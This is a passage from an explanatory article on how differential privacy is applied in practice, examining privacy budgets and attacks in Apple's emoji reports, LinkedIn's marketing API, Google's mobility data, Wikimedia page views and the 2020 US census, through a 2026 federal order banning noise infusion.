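Suppose someone types the same emoji every day, and an attacker with all 30 reports wants to know whether it is the heart or the skull. Only two entries in each report matter. In 78% of reports, neither entry flips, and the report favours the true emoji by the full factor of e^4, or about 55. In 21%, one entry flips and the report favours neither emoji. In 1.4%, both flip and the report favours the wrong emoji by the same factor. On average, a month of reports favours the true emoji by a factor of about e^91. So when the habit is steady and the reports can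 be linked, the actual privacy loss is close to the worst case. A week of reports would usually be enough to pick out a person's constant favourite among all 2,600 emoji.

If the reports are not linked, the attacker has only unconnected rows from millions of phones, and each person's privacy loss stays at 4 per report. Apple says it aims for this by sending reports without device identifiers, discarding IP addresses on arrival and shuffling the records. If the reports are linked but the person types a different emoji every day, they give less evidence about any one emoji. The user-day guarantee then works as intended, since each report concerns only that day's choice.

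Noisy reports can reveal a person's habits even when their individual choices vary. *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that looks for a preference among groups of items, such as emoji with the same skin tone or news websites with the same political leaning. It combines all of a person's noisy reports and calculates the probability that each group is the favourite. In simulations with Apple's parameters, the attack did much better than guessing once it had enough reports. The most exposed people often chose items from these groups and nearly always from the same group. The attack also estimates how likely its answer is to be right, so an attacker could single out these people. Gadotti and colleagues found it very effective on Twitter users who frequently typed emoji with skin tones.

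The attack needs reports linked to the same person, and Gadotti and colleagues acknowledge that Apple says it removes the identifiers. They reply that people must then trust Apple, which local noise was meant to make unnecessary. They add that if Apple can be trusted to remove identifiers, it could in most settings collect the true emoji without them and protect people just as well. This goes a little too far, because the noise still limits what one report reveals if a thief or a dishonest employee obtains it along with its sender's address. But at ε = 4 that limit is loose, allowing the probability of a 50% guess to rise to 98%. Apple keeps the reports for up to 18 months, so if it did keep identifiers, it could hold about 550 daily emoji reports from one person.

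One remedy would be a lifetime budget, after which the device stops reporting, but the statistics would gradually lose their most regular users. Google's RAPPOR, which Chrome once used to collect statistics such as people's homepages, instead generated the noise for a value once and reused it, so repeated reports of that value added little to the privacy loss. According to AppleInsider, Google put the lifetime maximum for Chrome at 8 to 9. LinkedIn's researchers calculate a loss of 769 a month for a RAPPOR user whose value is new in every report, because each new value needs fresh noise.

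### LinkedIn: noise on the answers

LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API lets marketers ask which articles a group of members, such as engineers in San Francisco, is engaging with. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) describes the system as it was when only trusted partners could use it.

If LinkedIn released exact totals for large groups, someone could subtract one total from another to learn about a single member, as with the clinic's monthly counts. For example, a marketer could ask for the top articles among chief executives in India, and then among chief executives who are in India or work at LinkedIn. The difference between the answers would show what LinkedIn's own chief executive has been reading. LinkedIn therefore adds Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 19 to every count.

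An analyst could still ask the same question many times and average the answers to reduce the noise. To prevent this, LinkedIn computes the noise from the question, the date and a secret key. Everyone who asks the same question on the same day therefore gets the same answer, so two analysts gain nothing by averaging their answers either. LinkedIn had used the same technique in *PriPeARL* (2018), its earlier system for advertising statistics. The partners' own software limits analysts' ability to get fresh noise by rewording a question slightly.

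LinkedIn also gives each analyst a monthly budget of 3,000 units, each with an ε of 0.15. The number of units a question uses depends on how much one member can affect the answer. A table of members' main job titles uses one unit, because each member has only one main title. A list of the top ten articles uses up to 21 units (a total ε of 3.15): one for choosing each article, one for each count, and one for the threshold that hides rare articles. Ted lists the system's ε as 0.15 per query, but this is true only for questions that use one unit. An analyst may also ask only 30 questions a month that could return articles not specified in advance.

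Rogers and colleagues chose these numbers by estimating how well particular attacks would work:

| Attack | Setting that limits it | Estimated result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question every day for 30 days and average the answers | ε = 0.15 per unit | Rounding gives the exact count about 11% of the time, if the data never changes |
| Compare two long lists whose groups differ by one member | 3,000 units a month | On average, no more than one article has an almost exact count in both lists |
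| Wait for an article that only one member has read to appear in a list | 30 questions a month, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ each | About 1 chance in 400 million |

LinkedIn also checked how marketers already used the service. More than 93% of them would have stayed within the budget of 3,000 units, and more than 95% within the limit of 30 questions. The budget therefore partly reflects what customers wanted.

Simple addition gives a monthly ε of 450 for 3,000 units. Rogers and colleagues report 34.9, from a tighter formula that allows a δ of 7 × 10⁻⁹. Like Apple's 120, this is far too large to guarantee anything by itself, and they concede that a guarantee stops being very meaningful once ε is much above 1. They argue that other safeguards matter too, and that limiting ε to 1 might have allowed each analyst only one top-ten list.

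Their defence holds up for the comparison they feared most. An analyst who used all 30 questions on 15 pairs of lists, to learn whether a certain chief executive had read a certain article, would guess right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The defence is weaker against an analyst who could direct the whole budget at one member and who knew everyone else's data. The average loss in that case is about 8.4 of the 34.9, and the rest allows for very unlucky noise, but a loss of 8.4 is enough to turn even odds into more than 4,000 to 1. The protection therefore depends heavily on what the software lets analysts ask.

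The 34.9 figure also covers only one analyst and one month. If two analysts pool their results, the loss can double, and LinkedIn assumes that they don't. Rogers and colleagues justify the monthly renewal on the grounds that LinkedIn deletes the data after 30 days, so a new budget applies to new activity. But the months overlap, because an article that a member read on 20 January is still in the data when the budget renews in February. Deletion also doesn't affect answers that marketers have saved. A member who reads about the same illness every month accumulates privacy loss from month to month, just as an iPhone owner with a favourite emoji does from day to day.

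### Whom each system asks people to trust

LinkedIn's members have to trust LinkedIn with their true activity, but they already do, because they read on its website. The noise protects them from the marketers. Apple doesn't need to know what people type on their phones, and local noise lets it collect statistics without finding out. Outsiders can also inspect the noise on the device, as Tang and colleagues did, but they can't check that Apple's servers discard the identifiers.

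LinkedIn could hardly have used the local model, because marketers ask about narrow groups. In a group of 5,000 people, local noise at ε = 0.15 would give each count a standard deviation of about 940, compared with 19 in the central system.

Shuffled and distributed designs lie between the two. Nobody can tell who sent which report, so everyone's noise helps to hide each person. Suppose 10,000 people answer a yes-or-no question with the two-coin method. Each answer on its own has an ε of 1.1. Mixing the answers leaves only the number of "yes" answers, and the coins give that number a standard deviation of about 43. This is more than the 31 that a clinic would need for ε = 0.1 with Gaussian noise, so the guarantee for the mixed answers is more than ten times as strict as for a single answer.

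Google uses such a design to discover new words that people type on Gboard, its Android keyboard. Ted gives the local ε as 10 and the central ε after mixing as 0.32, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Mixing lowers ε this much only when very many people take part. At a local ε of 10, a device would falsify a yes-or-no answer only about once in 22,000 times, so among 10,000 people there would often be no false answers to conceal anyone's true one, while among ten million there would be about 450.

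The figure of 0.32 also holds only if the mixing works as promised. If the party that mixes the reports keeps a record of who sent them, the guarantee weakens to 10. Apple also shuffles its reports, and Ted expects that counting this would improve its central figure, but Apple does the shuffling on its own servers. Google's figure applies to one word at a time, and one person can contribute up to 60 words in 60 days, so the guarantee for everything a person typed is much weaker than 0.32.

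## Google's mobility data and Wikimedia's page views: what one protected unit covers

Google had already had trouble with a small ε and a narrow unit in an earlier travel dataset. It covered more than 300 million people who had switched on Location History, a setting that records where their phones go. Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2019) used the data in *Hierarchical organization of urban mobility and its connection with city livability* to compare how people move around cities. They described their privacy loss of ε = 0.66 as "very strong". They wrote that an attacker guessing whether a certain user was in the data could improve on a random guess by at most about 16%. They did not say which unit the 0.66 applied to.

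### One trip in one week

For each week of 2016, Google counted the users who travelled at least once from one area of about 1.3 square kilometres to another. It added Laplace noise with a scale of 1/0.66 to every count, so the noise was within ±4.5 about 95% of the time, and then deleted any noisy count below 100.

The published figures all follow from applying this procedure to a single count. Since e^0.66 is 1.93, an attacker who starts out 50% sure can become at most 66% sure, a rise of 16 percentage points. The stated δ of 2.1 × 10⁻²⁹ is the chance that noise lifts a lone traveller's count from 1 to 100 or more, or ½ · e^(−0.66 × 99). But someone who goes to work, to a gym and to a parent's house in the same week adds to several counts, and Google did not limit how many counts one person could add to.

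Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye (2022), in *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice*, took the 16% guarantee to cover a whole person, as its wording suggested. It would then hold only if nobody made more than one trip a week. They checked this condition against the data for Atlanta, which had 46,333 connections between areas, each with at least 100 travellers. If each person made only one trip, those connections would require at least 4.6 million people, which is implausible in a city of about 5 million where many people do not use Google Maps.

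They then ran the attack behind the 16% figure, using trips they had reconstructed from mobile phone records. The attacker knows everyone else's trips and the trips the victim would have made, and subtracts everyone else's trips from the published counts. This leaves either noise alone or noise plus the victim's trips, and a statistical test picks the more likely case. The table combines their results for 3 and 32 trips with figures for 1 and 10 trips calculated from the same test.

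| Different trips in the week | Total ε | Highest certainty, starting at 50% | How often the attack is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 66% | 64% |
| 3 | 1.98 | 88% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 6.6 | 99.9% | 83% |
| 32 | 21.1 | practically 100% | 95.4% |

The last row describes one of the three researchers, whose phone recorded 39 trips in a typical week, 32 of them different. For a person who makes ten different trips, the weekly loss is 10 × 0.66 = 6.6, which can raise an attacker's odds from even to 735 to 1. The attack is less accurate than those odds imply because the full loss rarely occurs.

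The privacy loss also adds up across weeks. Ten trips repeated every week for a year give a total ε of 343. Houssiau and colleagues allowed for up to 70 trips a week and calculated an ε of 46.2 a week and about 2,400 a year. Even someone whose only regular trip is a commute has a yearly ε of 34, and an attacker who combined all 52 weeks would be right about 98% of the time.

In *Reply to: On the difficulty of achieving differential privacy in practice*, Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2022) explained that the protected unit was whether a user had made a trip from area A to area B in week W. They agreed that the 16% figure did not hold for the whole dataset and that they "should have been more specific". They still called the data anonymous for all practical purposes because Google counted repeated trips only once, its areas were large enough to merge some trips that Houssiau and colleagues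 had counted separately, and no real attacker knows everyone else's movements.

Houssiau and colleagues had already left out repeated trips, which lowered the figure from 39 to 32. Larger areas would lower it somewhat further. The point about real attackers is fair, and Houssiau and colleagues had called the attack probably unrealistic for data that Google shares with trusted researchers. But the 16% was a limit on that same all-knowing attacker, so anyone who quotes it has to accept what the attacker can do with ten trips.

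*The impact of inter-city mobility on urban welfare* (2021), a later study that used Google's mobility data, describes the noise on one weekly count in enough detail for a careful reader to work out the unit of privacy. Dibia, Lu and colleagues interviewed 12 experts on differential privacy for *We Need a Standard*, which cites the dispute as a case where an unclear unit misled even specialists.

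### One day of the pandemic

In April 2020 Google began publishing reports on how much people's movements had changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports*, Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues (2020) defined neighbouring datasets as those that differ in one user's data on one day, so the protected unit is one user-day. They also limited how much each user could contribute per day, which allows the total privacy loss for that day to be calculated.

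Google counted visits to seven kinds of public places, such as parks and pharmacies, measured the average time people spent at home, and counted the people who spent more than an hour at work. It published each figure for countries, for states or similar regions, and for counties. A visit to a park therefore appears in three counts, and the privacy losses add up to 0.11 + 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.44.

| Figure | ε for country, state and county | Most that one user can affect at each level in a day | Total ε |
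|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to public places | 0.11, 0.11, 0.22 | 4 counts | 1.76 |
| Time at home | 0.11, 0.11, 0.22 | 1 average | 0.44 |
| People at work | 0.11, 0.11, 0.22 | 1 count | 0.44 |
| All | | | 2.64 |

When someone exceeds the cap of four entries, Google chooses at random which ones to keep. For example, someone who visits all seven kinds of places in two neighbouring countries on the same day has 14 entries at country level, and Google discards ten. The cap discards little data, because 99% of users in the United States had three or fewer entries a day on average at county level.

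Google calculates the average time at home from two noisy figures, the total hours and the number of people. It subtracts 12 from each person's hours before summing, so that each value lies between −12 and 12 instead of 0 and 24, and adds 12 back to the average. One person can then change the sum by at most 12 hours, which halves the noise. For a county, the noise on the sum has a standard deviation of 154 hours. That typically shifts the average by about a minute with 10,000 users and by half an hour with 300.

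Google published each result as a percentage change from the median for the same weekday in January and early February 2020. To avoid unreliable figures, it left out any change with at least a 5% chance of being wrong by more than ten percentage points, and any figure based on a noisy count below 100 people. Both rules use only noisy data, so applying them uses no additional privacy budget.

An attacker who starts at 50% certainty can reach at most 93% about a person's whole day, and 61% about whether the person was at work that day. A routine is much less protected. Someone who goes to work 20 days a month has a privacy loss of up to 8.8 from the workplace counts alone, and 110 over a year of 250 working days. An attacker who had all the noisy counts and knew everyone else's movements could tell whether this person went to work regularly with 72% accuracy after a month and 98% after a year.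 Google published only percentage changes, so outsiders had less information, but the daily guarantee sets no limit on what a year of reports reveals.

The 2.64 figure also leaves out some releases. When Google improved its calculations, it compared old and new figures for past periods and used extra privacy budget for the comparison, typically a tenth of the usual amount. Ted points out that Google never gave a total for this extra budget.

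### Wikimedia's logs

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has published the number of views of each page for almost 20 years. Editors use the counts to decide which articles to improve, and they asked for counts by country. An editor's country can be sensitive, because their changes to articles are public and a government may want to know where they live.

In 2021 the Foundation began publishing view counts by country, rounded up to the next hundred, for pages with more than 1,000 views a day from one country. *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can exploit such a threshold. The attacker has bots view an obscure page exactly 1,000 times a day from every country and emails the victim a link to it. If the victim opens the link, the page appears in the data for the victim's country. The same method could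 reveal whether someone known to be one of the few Malaysian speakers in Luxembourg has read a controversial article in Malaysian.

Differential privacy would prevent this, but it requires a limit on what one reader can add to the counts, and the Foundation's logs do not identify readers. Most readers never log in, and Wikimedia deliberately sets no identifying cookie. After 90 days it reduces the anonymous records to hourly totals. In *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees*, Adeleye, Berghel and colleagues (2023) explain how the team chose a different unit of privacy for each form of the logs.

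For old data, Wikimedia had only view totals, which did not show whether 40 views came from 40 people or from one, so it protected a fixed number of views a day. Laplace noise of scale 30 gives an ε of at most 1 for any difference of up to 30 views. The guarantee is therefore weaker for people who viewed more pages. For a single day in 2018, ε is 0.1 for someone who viewed three pages and 10 for someone who viewed 300.

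Before 9 February 2017, the system also counted a view each time an editor refreshed the preview of an unfinished edit. A long editing session could produce many views of one page, so the team protected 300 views a day for that period, which made the noise ten times as large.

| | July 2015 to 8 February 2017 | 9 February 2017 to 5 February 2023 | Since 6 February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected each day | 300 views | 30 views | one device's counted views |
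| Guarantee | ε = 1 | ε = 1 | ρ = 0.015 |
| 95% range of the noise | ±900 | ±90 | ±36 |
| Lowest count published | 3,500 | 450 | 90 |
| Counts above a cut-off that are missing | under 3% (above 3,500) | under 3% (above 450) | under 0.1% (above 150) |
| Published counts whose true value is zero | under 20% | under 0.1% | under 0.01% |

In the oldest data, up to 40% of the 1,000 largest counts are missing. With the new method, the Wikimedia Foundation publishes a median of 360,000 counts a day by country, up from 9,000.

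### Counting on the reader's device

The team settled on the new method after a long discussion on Phabricator, Wikimedia's public task tracker. Protecting single views was the simplest option because it needs no identifier, but an engineer notes in *Apache Beam go prototype code for DP evaluation* (2021) that a reader with ten views would then have a privacy loss of 10ε. The participants worried most about heavy readers who also edit. To find an editor's country, an attacker can look up which 50 articles the editor changed on a certain day and check which country has slightly more views than expected on all 50.

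Another option was to guess who was who from a reader's IP address and browser type. However, phones change addresses during the day, and many people can share one address. The team could also have given each browser an identifying cookie, capped the views with its help and deleted it after 24 hours. One participant objected that "today we toss it, and in the future we might not". The team chose to let the reader's device do the capping:

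1. When a reader opens a page, the device turns the page's number into a scrambled code and compares it with the codes it has stored that day.
2. If the code is new and the device has stored fewer than ten, it stores the code and marks the view as one to count.
3. Otherwise it marks the view as one to ignore. Wikimedia receives each view with this yes-or-no mark and no identifier.
4. The next day, the server lists all pages with at least 150 views worldwide, which is public information, and pairs each page with every country on a fixed list. It counts the marked views for each pair.
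5. The server adds Gaussian noise to every count, including the zeros, and deletes results below 90.

A device can therefore change at most ten counts, each by 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of √(10/(2 × 0.015)) = 18.3. *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees*, a case study by Tumult Labs, which helped the Foundation, describes how the company's engineers had to extend their software to handle this unusual unit of ten records, each in a different count.

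Suppose an attacker now tries the trick with the emailed link and has 90 bots view the page from each country. The page appears in the data for a given country on 50% of days if the victim does not open the link and on 52% if they do. But Triedman and colleagues report that the Foundation also still publishes the rounded data, which the noise does not protect.

The method protects a device, which is not quite the same as protecting a person. If someone reads the same ten pages on a phone and a laptop, each count changes by 2 and ρ rises fourfold to 0.06. Clearing the cookies has the same effect. The guarantee also covers only one day. An attacker who knows everything else and is trying to tell whether a device viewed a certain ten pages would guess right 53% of the time after one day. If the reader returned to the same ten pages every day, the attacker's success rate would rise to 68% after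 a month and 95% after a year. Adeleye and colleagues acknowledge that long-term habits could show up in the data. The noise also doesn't hide the behavior of a group, such as the speakers of a minority language, so the Foundation leaves out some countries it considers dangerous for journalists or internet freedom.

### Thresholds, errors and the budget

The team used three measures of accuracy: how far the published counts were from the true ones, how many real counts were missing, and how many published counts had a true value of zero. Raising the publication threshold removes false entries but also real ones.

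An early proposal in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Evaluate a differentially private solution to release wikipedia's project-title-country data* used Laplace noise with a scale of 10 and a rule from a Google release, which kept a figure if it had at least a 50% chance of being within 25% of the truth. That gave a threshold of 28 views. The rule works for a limited number of regions, but English Wikipedia has over six million articles, and most have hardly any views from a given country. A page with no views has a 3% chance of reaching 28 through noise alone, which would produce about 180,000 false entries per country, so the proposal raised the threshold to 150.

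Adeleye and colleagues were able to lower the threshold to 90 because large errors are much rarer with Gaussian noise than with Laplace noise. They also say that Gaussian noise let them add less noise overall, but this is doubtful with only ten pages, since Laplace noise at ε = 1 would have a standard deviation of 14, compared with 18.3 for the Gaussian noise. However, Laplace noise would push an empty count above 90 about 150 times as often, so the team would have needed a threshold of about 140 to keep out as many false entries.

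Published counts near the threshold are still rough. If a page has 90 views, the noisy count has a 99% chance of being within 50% of the true count but only a 38% chance of being within 10%. The data's users found this acceptable and told the team they cared most about popular pages.

The team chose the budget largely by convention. Early in the discussion, a participant said "it's not clear to me what an epsilon of 1 means". The proposal with the threshold of 28 started from the field's usual ε = 1 and halved it to 0.5, so that the total would still be 1 for people who appeared in the logs as two users. The final value of ρ = 0.015 corresponds to ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁷, or to 0.72 at the δ of 10⁻⁵ that Ted uses. Adeleye and colleagues defend it as conservative and lower than the budgets of most deployments. Tumult Labs adds that tests at this budget gave data of acceptable quality.

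These tests themselves caused a small loss of privacy. The team chose the cap and the thresholds by comparing noisy counts with true ones, so those settings depend slightly on the private data, and the stated guarantee doesn't cover that dependence. The team kept the detailed results secret and published only approximate accuracy figures. Adeleye and colleagues accept the criticism and call for research on how much such tuning reveals.

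### Working out a person's contribution

Many datasets have no natural limit on how many records a person can add. On Wikipedia, one device could contribute up to 800 views a day before the system classified it as automated. Without a cap on each user's views, Wikimedia would have needed to add noise with a 95% range of about ±2,400 to every count to hide such a user at ε = 1.

Before choosing ε, a publisher therefore has to work out what data one person can add, over what period, and which identifier could be used to cap that person's contributions. The publisher also needs these facts to apply NIST's test of whether an attacker's two hypotheses are neighbours.

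| Release | What one person can add | Period | Identifier that enforces the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's urban mobility data | 1 to each pair of areas, for any number of pairs | a week | Google's user records, used only to remove repeated trips |
| Google's pandemic reports | 4 public-place entries, 1 home and 1 workplace at each level | a day | Google's user records |
| Wikimedia, 2015 to February 2023 | any number of views | none | none |
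| Wikimedia since February 2023 | 1 to each of 10 pages | a day | codes stored on the device |

Google could have capped the number of trips each user contributed to the urban data, since it knew which trips belonged to the same user. With a limit of ten different trips and a total ε of 0.66 for a person's whole week, the 95% range of the noise would have grown from ±4.5 to ±45. The smallest published counts were about 100, so many of them would have become useless, while counts for the busiest routes would have been little affected.

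Some publishers that don't cap each person's contributions set the noise to protect typical users. Facebook did this for its dataset on the web links that people share and view. The unit is a single action, but Ted reports that Facebook chose the noise so that, for each type of action, 99% of users have an ε of at most 0.41 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The most active 1% have weaker protection, with no fixed limit on their ε. An engineer suggested the same approach to Wikimedia in 2020. If 99% of readers viewed fewer than five pages a day, an ε of 0.2 per view would give them a daily ε of at most 1. This approach would give the least protection to heavy readers and editors, the people the team was most worried about.

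Protecting a longer period also reduces accuracy. If Wikimedia wanted ρ = 0.015 to cover a reader's whole month, while still counting up to ten pages a day, it would have to split the budget across 30 days. The standard deviation of the noise would rise from 18.3 to 100, and the threshold from 90 to about 490. Wikimedia could keep the noise at its current level by counting only ten pages per reader per month, but each reader's device would then have to keep a record of the pages read that month.

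## The 2020 US census and the 2026 ban on noise

The US Census Bureau doesn't have to work out which records belong to the same person, as Wikimedia did with page views, because each resident should appear on only one form every ten years. Its difficulty is the number of figures it publishes about those residents, including figures for census blocks, the smallest areas, which have about 40 residents on average. Title 13, the law that governs the census, makes it a crime to publish data in a form that identifies anyone's answers.

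From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau relied mainly on record swapping to meet this duty. For the 2020 census it switched to differential privacy. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned both methods.

### Rebuilding the 2010 records

In record swapping, an agency picks some households, especially ones that stand out among their neighbours, and exchanges their records with those of similar households elsewhere before it compiles the tables. A reader who finds a lone Asian family in a block's figures can't be sure the family lives there. But most records stay where they are, and the Bureau never said how many it moved. It assumed that combining people's records into tables protected everyone else.

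This assumption fails when many tables describe the same few people. Suppose a block has three residents and the agency publishes these counts:

| Table | Counts for the block |
|---|---|
| Sex by age | one woman aged 30–34, one man aged 30–34, one man over 65 |
| Race by age | White: one aged 30–34, one over 65; Asian: one aged 30–34 |
| Sex by race | White: one woman, one man; Asian: one man |

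No table combines sex, age and race, but a reader can work out all three residents' records. The third table shows that the Asian resident is a man, and the second shows that he is aged 30–34. The other two residents must then be a White woman aged 30–34 and a White man over 65.

Bureau researchers reconstructed individual records from the published tables of the 2010 census, which counted 308.7 million people. They treated the published figures as equations and searched for a list of people that satisfied them all at once. In their first experiment, 46% of the reconstructed records matched the confidential ones exactly on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, and 71% matched if age could be off by a year. They then looked up each block, sex and age in commercial databases that contain names. This attached names to 138 million records, and for 52 million of them, 17% of the population, the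 name and all the details were correct. An attacker with names and ages as accurate as the Bureau's own could have correctly identified 179 million people.

The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the experiment had no control group. In a block of a hundred people, a randomly chosen sex and age will often match a resident. In their simulation, people with randomly chosen sexes and ages matched a real resident of the block about 53% of the time. When they also gave each person the block's most common race and ethnicity, all four characteristics matched about 41% of the time, close to the Bureau's 46%. An outsider also had no obvious way to tell the 52 million correct names from the 86 million wrong ones.

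The Bureau's researchers answered both points in a later paper, which used 34 published tables and grouped ages into 38 bands. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list of records fits the tables, so an attacker can tell from the published figures alone that the reconstruction is exact. For people in those blocks whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common one around them, guessing the most common answer is always wrong. The attack inferred the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million of these people with 95% accuracy.

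Ruggles and Van Riper's objection makes the 46% figure much weaker evidence. It doesn't apply to the 3.4 million, who differ from their neighbours and are the people swapping was supposed to protect. The researchers also tried heavier swapping, but the attack still worked when the accuracy was similar to that of the 2020 method. In his blog post *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines argues that the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the figures more useful than the other methods that stopped the attack, not because of its mathematical appeal.

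### The TopDown algorithm

The Bureau's program for protecting the 2020 figures works from the nation down to the block, which gives the TopDown algorithm its name. For the redistricting file, which states use to draw electoral districts, it takes four steps:

1. It sorts the residents of each area into a table of 2,016 cells. The cells combine eight kinds of residence (a household or one of seven kinds of institution or shared housing), two age groups (under 18 and older), Hispanic or not, and 63 combinations of races.
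2. It takes several sets of counts from each table, such as the total population, residents by race, and all 2,016 cells, and gives each set a share of the privacy budget.
3. It adds noise to every count, including the zeros. The noise comes from the discrete Gaussian distribution, a version of the normal curve that produces only whole numbers.
4. It looks for the table of non-negative whole numbers that best fits the noisy national counts. It then splits this table among the states, each state's table among its counties, and so on, so that every level adds up to the one above.

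The only figures that stay exact are each state's total population, which decides its number of seats in the House of Representatives, and the numbers of housing units and of group facilities of each type in every block.

The unit of privacy is one person, and neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one person's record. The exact totals limit this guarantee. It cannot hide which state a person lives in, because moving their record from Ohio to Utah would change two published state populations.

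Replacing a person lowers one count in a set by 1 and raises another by 1. The sum of the squared changes is 2, so a set of counts with budget ρ needs noise with a standard deviation of 1/√ρ. The redistricting file gave persons a total ρ of 2.56, which the Bureau divided among six levels:

| Level | Share of the budget | ρ | Standard deviation if spent on one set of counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% | 0.06 | 3.9 |
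| State | 35.1% | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| County | 10.9% | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| Tract (about 4,000 people) | 16.8% | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| Block group | 30.6% | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Block | 4.0% | 0.10 | 3.1 |

Most counts have more noise than the last column shows, because the Bureau divides each level's share of the privacy budget among several sets of counts. Block groups get a large share because the Bureau redrew them, only for adding noise, to follow the borders of towns and reservations more closely.

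The shares determine what an attacker can learn. Suppose an attacker knows every other record in the country and has two equally likely guesses about one person. If the guesses place the person in different blocks of the same block group, only the block counts differ, and the attacker will guess right at most 59% of the time. If the guesses differ in the person's race, the counts differ at every level, and the limit rises to about 87%.

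### How the budget rose

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of senior Bureau officials, set the privacy budget. In a 2018 rehearsal of the census, ε was 0.25. The Bureau then ran successive versions of the algorithm on the 2010 records and published the results so that users could compare them with the figures they already had.

| Version | ε for persons | ε for housing units | Total |
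|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 2020 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final decision, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

For the April version, the Bureau set an accuracy target for redistricting. In areas of at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population had to be within five percentage points of the true share at least 95% of the time. Users still complained of errors in small towns and minority populations, and the committee raised the budget again. Most of the increase went to total population and to race and ethnicity in tracts and block groups. For persons, ρ rose to about two and a half times its April value. That increase would have cut the standard deviation of the noise by a little over a third if the Bureau had spread it evenly.

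The announced ε of 19.61 somewhat overstates the privacy loss because it adds two figures that the Bureau converted separately at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Converting the file's whole ρ of 2.63 in one step with the simple formula gives about 18.2, or 13.6 at NIST's usual δ of 10⁻⁵. Both are far above the range NIST calls conservative. The committee had in effect asked how much accuracy the law's main use required and accepted the resulting privacy loss.

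The budget also covered only one file. The next large file, published in May 2023 with detailed ages and household types, added a ρ of 4.96 for persons and 7.70 for housing units, bringing the total for the two files to 15.29. For the all-knowing attacker trying to learn a person's race, the second file raises the limit from 87% to about 97%. Files on detailed ethnic groups and on households used more budget.

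### Errors from noise and errors from fitting

The errors are tiny for large areas. When the Bureau ran the final settings on the 2010 records, county populations were off by about two people on average. Missing people in the count matters far more at that scale. The Bureau's follow-up survey suggests that the 2020 census missed about 3.5% of Florida's population, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce* (2026).

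The 2020 tables can be wrong about individual blocks. For example, they place 14 people in a Chicago block that consists of a bend in the river. The noise causes some of these errors and the fitting causes the rest, and the two kinds of error behave differently.

Suppose a county has 100 blocks, and 1,000 members of a minority live there, 100 in each of ten blocks and none in the other 90. The Bureau adds noise with a standard deviation of 3.1 to each block's count and fits the results to the county total of 1,000. About half of the empty blocks get a negative count, which the program has to raise to zero. That would push the sum above 1,000, so the program lowers the positive counts, by about 2.8 each with an ordinary least-squares fit, stopping at zero. As a result, about 28 people are moved from the ten blocks where the minority lives to the empty ones.

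Noise alone would often be less accurate for a single block. It would make an empty block wrong by 2.5 people on average, while the fitted count averages only 0.3. But noise is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, so the errors partly cancel when blocks are added together. With noise alone, the ten communities' combined count would typically be off by about 10, whereas the fit lowers all ten counts. Someone who uses the fitted counts to build an electoral district from blocks where a minority is concentrated will therefore tend to find too few of its members.

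Kosuke Imai and colleagues at Harvard found errors of this sort in the April 2021 version, where precincts with mixed populations tended to lose people. To measure how much of the error came from fitting, researchers needed the noisy counts from before that step. A Columbia University professor requested them and sued the Bureau in October 2022 after it missed the deadline to respond, according to the American Redistricting Project. The Bureau released noisy counts in 2023. Imai's group concluded that they were too noisy to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial residents. The group also concluded that fitting removed much of the noise and that the final figures were about as accurate as those from swapping. The errors were still sizeable for places with few people.

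For decades, swapping had put errors about as large as those of 2020 into the tables, but the Bureau kept its swapping settings secret, so nobody outside could measure the errors. After 2020, users could see them, and Desfontaines thinks this is a large part of why they objected.

### What the 2026 order allows

On 4 June 2026 the Secretary of Commerce signed Department Administrative Order 216-26, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (Department of Commerce, 2026), which sorts methods into three categories. The first choice is coarsening, which means publishing less detail by rounding, grouping or giving ranges. Suppression, or leaving figures out, is a last resort for cases where the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would largely ruin a product's accuracy or usefulness. The third, "noise infusion", covers any method that modifies a dataset by adding random values. The order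 forbids it for every statistical product of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts.

The order does not name individual techniques. In August the Census Bureau's leaders told a statistics conference that they would count differential privacy, swapping, random perturbation and most synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) as noise. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that some random methods are still allowed, including random subsampling and probabilistic rounding, because they leave the underlying records intact.

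The distinction has odd results. Probabilistic rounding to tens turns a count of 7 into 10 with 70% probability and into 0 otherwise. The error has a standard deviation of 4.6, compared with 3.1 for the noise in the example above. Rounding also protects people less reliably. A count of 9 becomes 0 one time in ten, but a count of 10 never does, so an attacker who knows of nine people in a block and sees a 0 can be certain that a tenth person does not live there.

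The table below shows how the main methods would treat the number of people from one minority in each of four blocks. The agency suppresses counts from 1 to 9 where necessary, and the noise values are one possible random draw.

| Block | True count | Rounded to tens | Suppressed | Swapped | Noise added | Noise, then fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | hidden | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
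| C | 12 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
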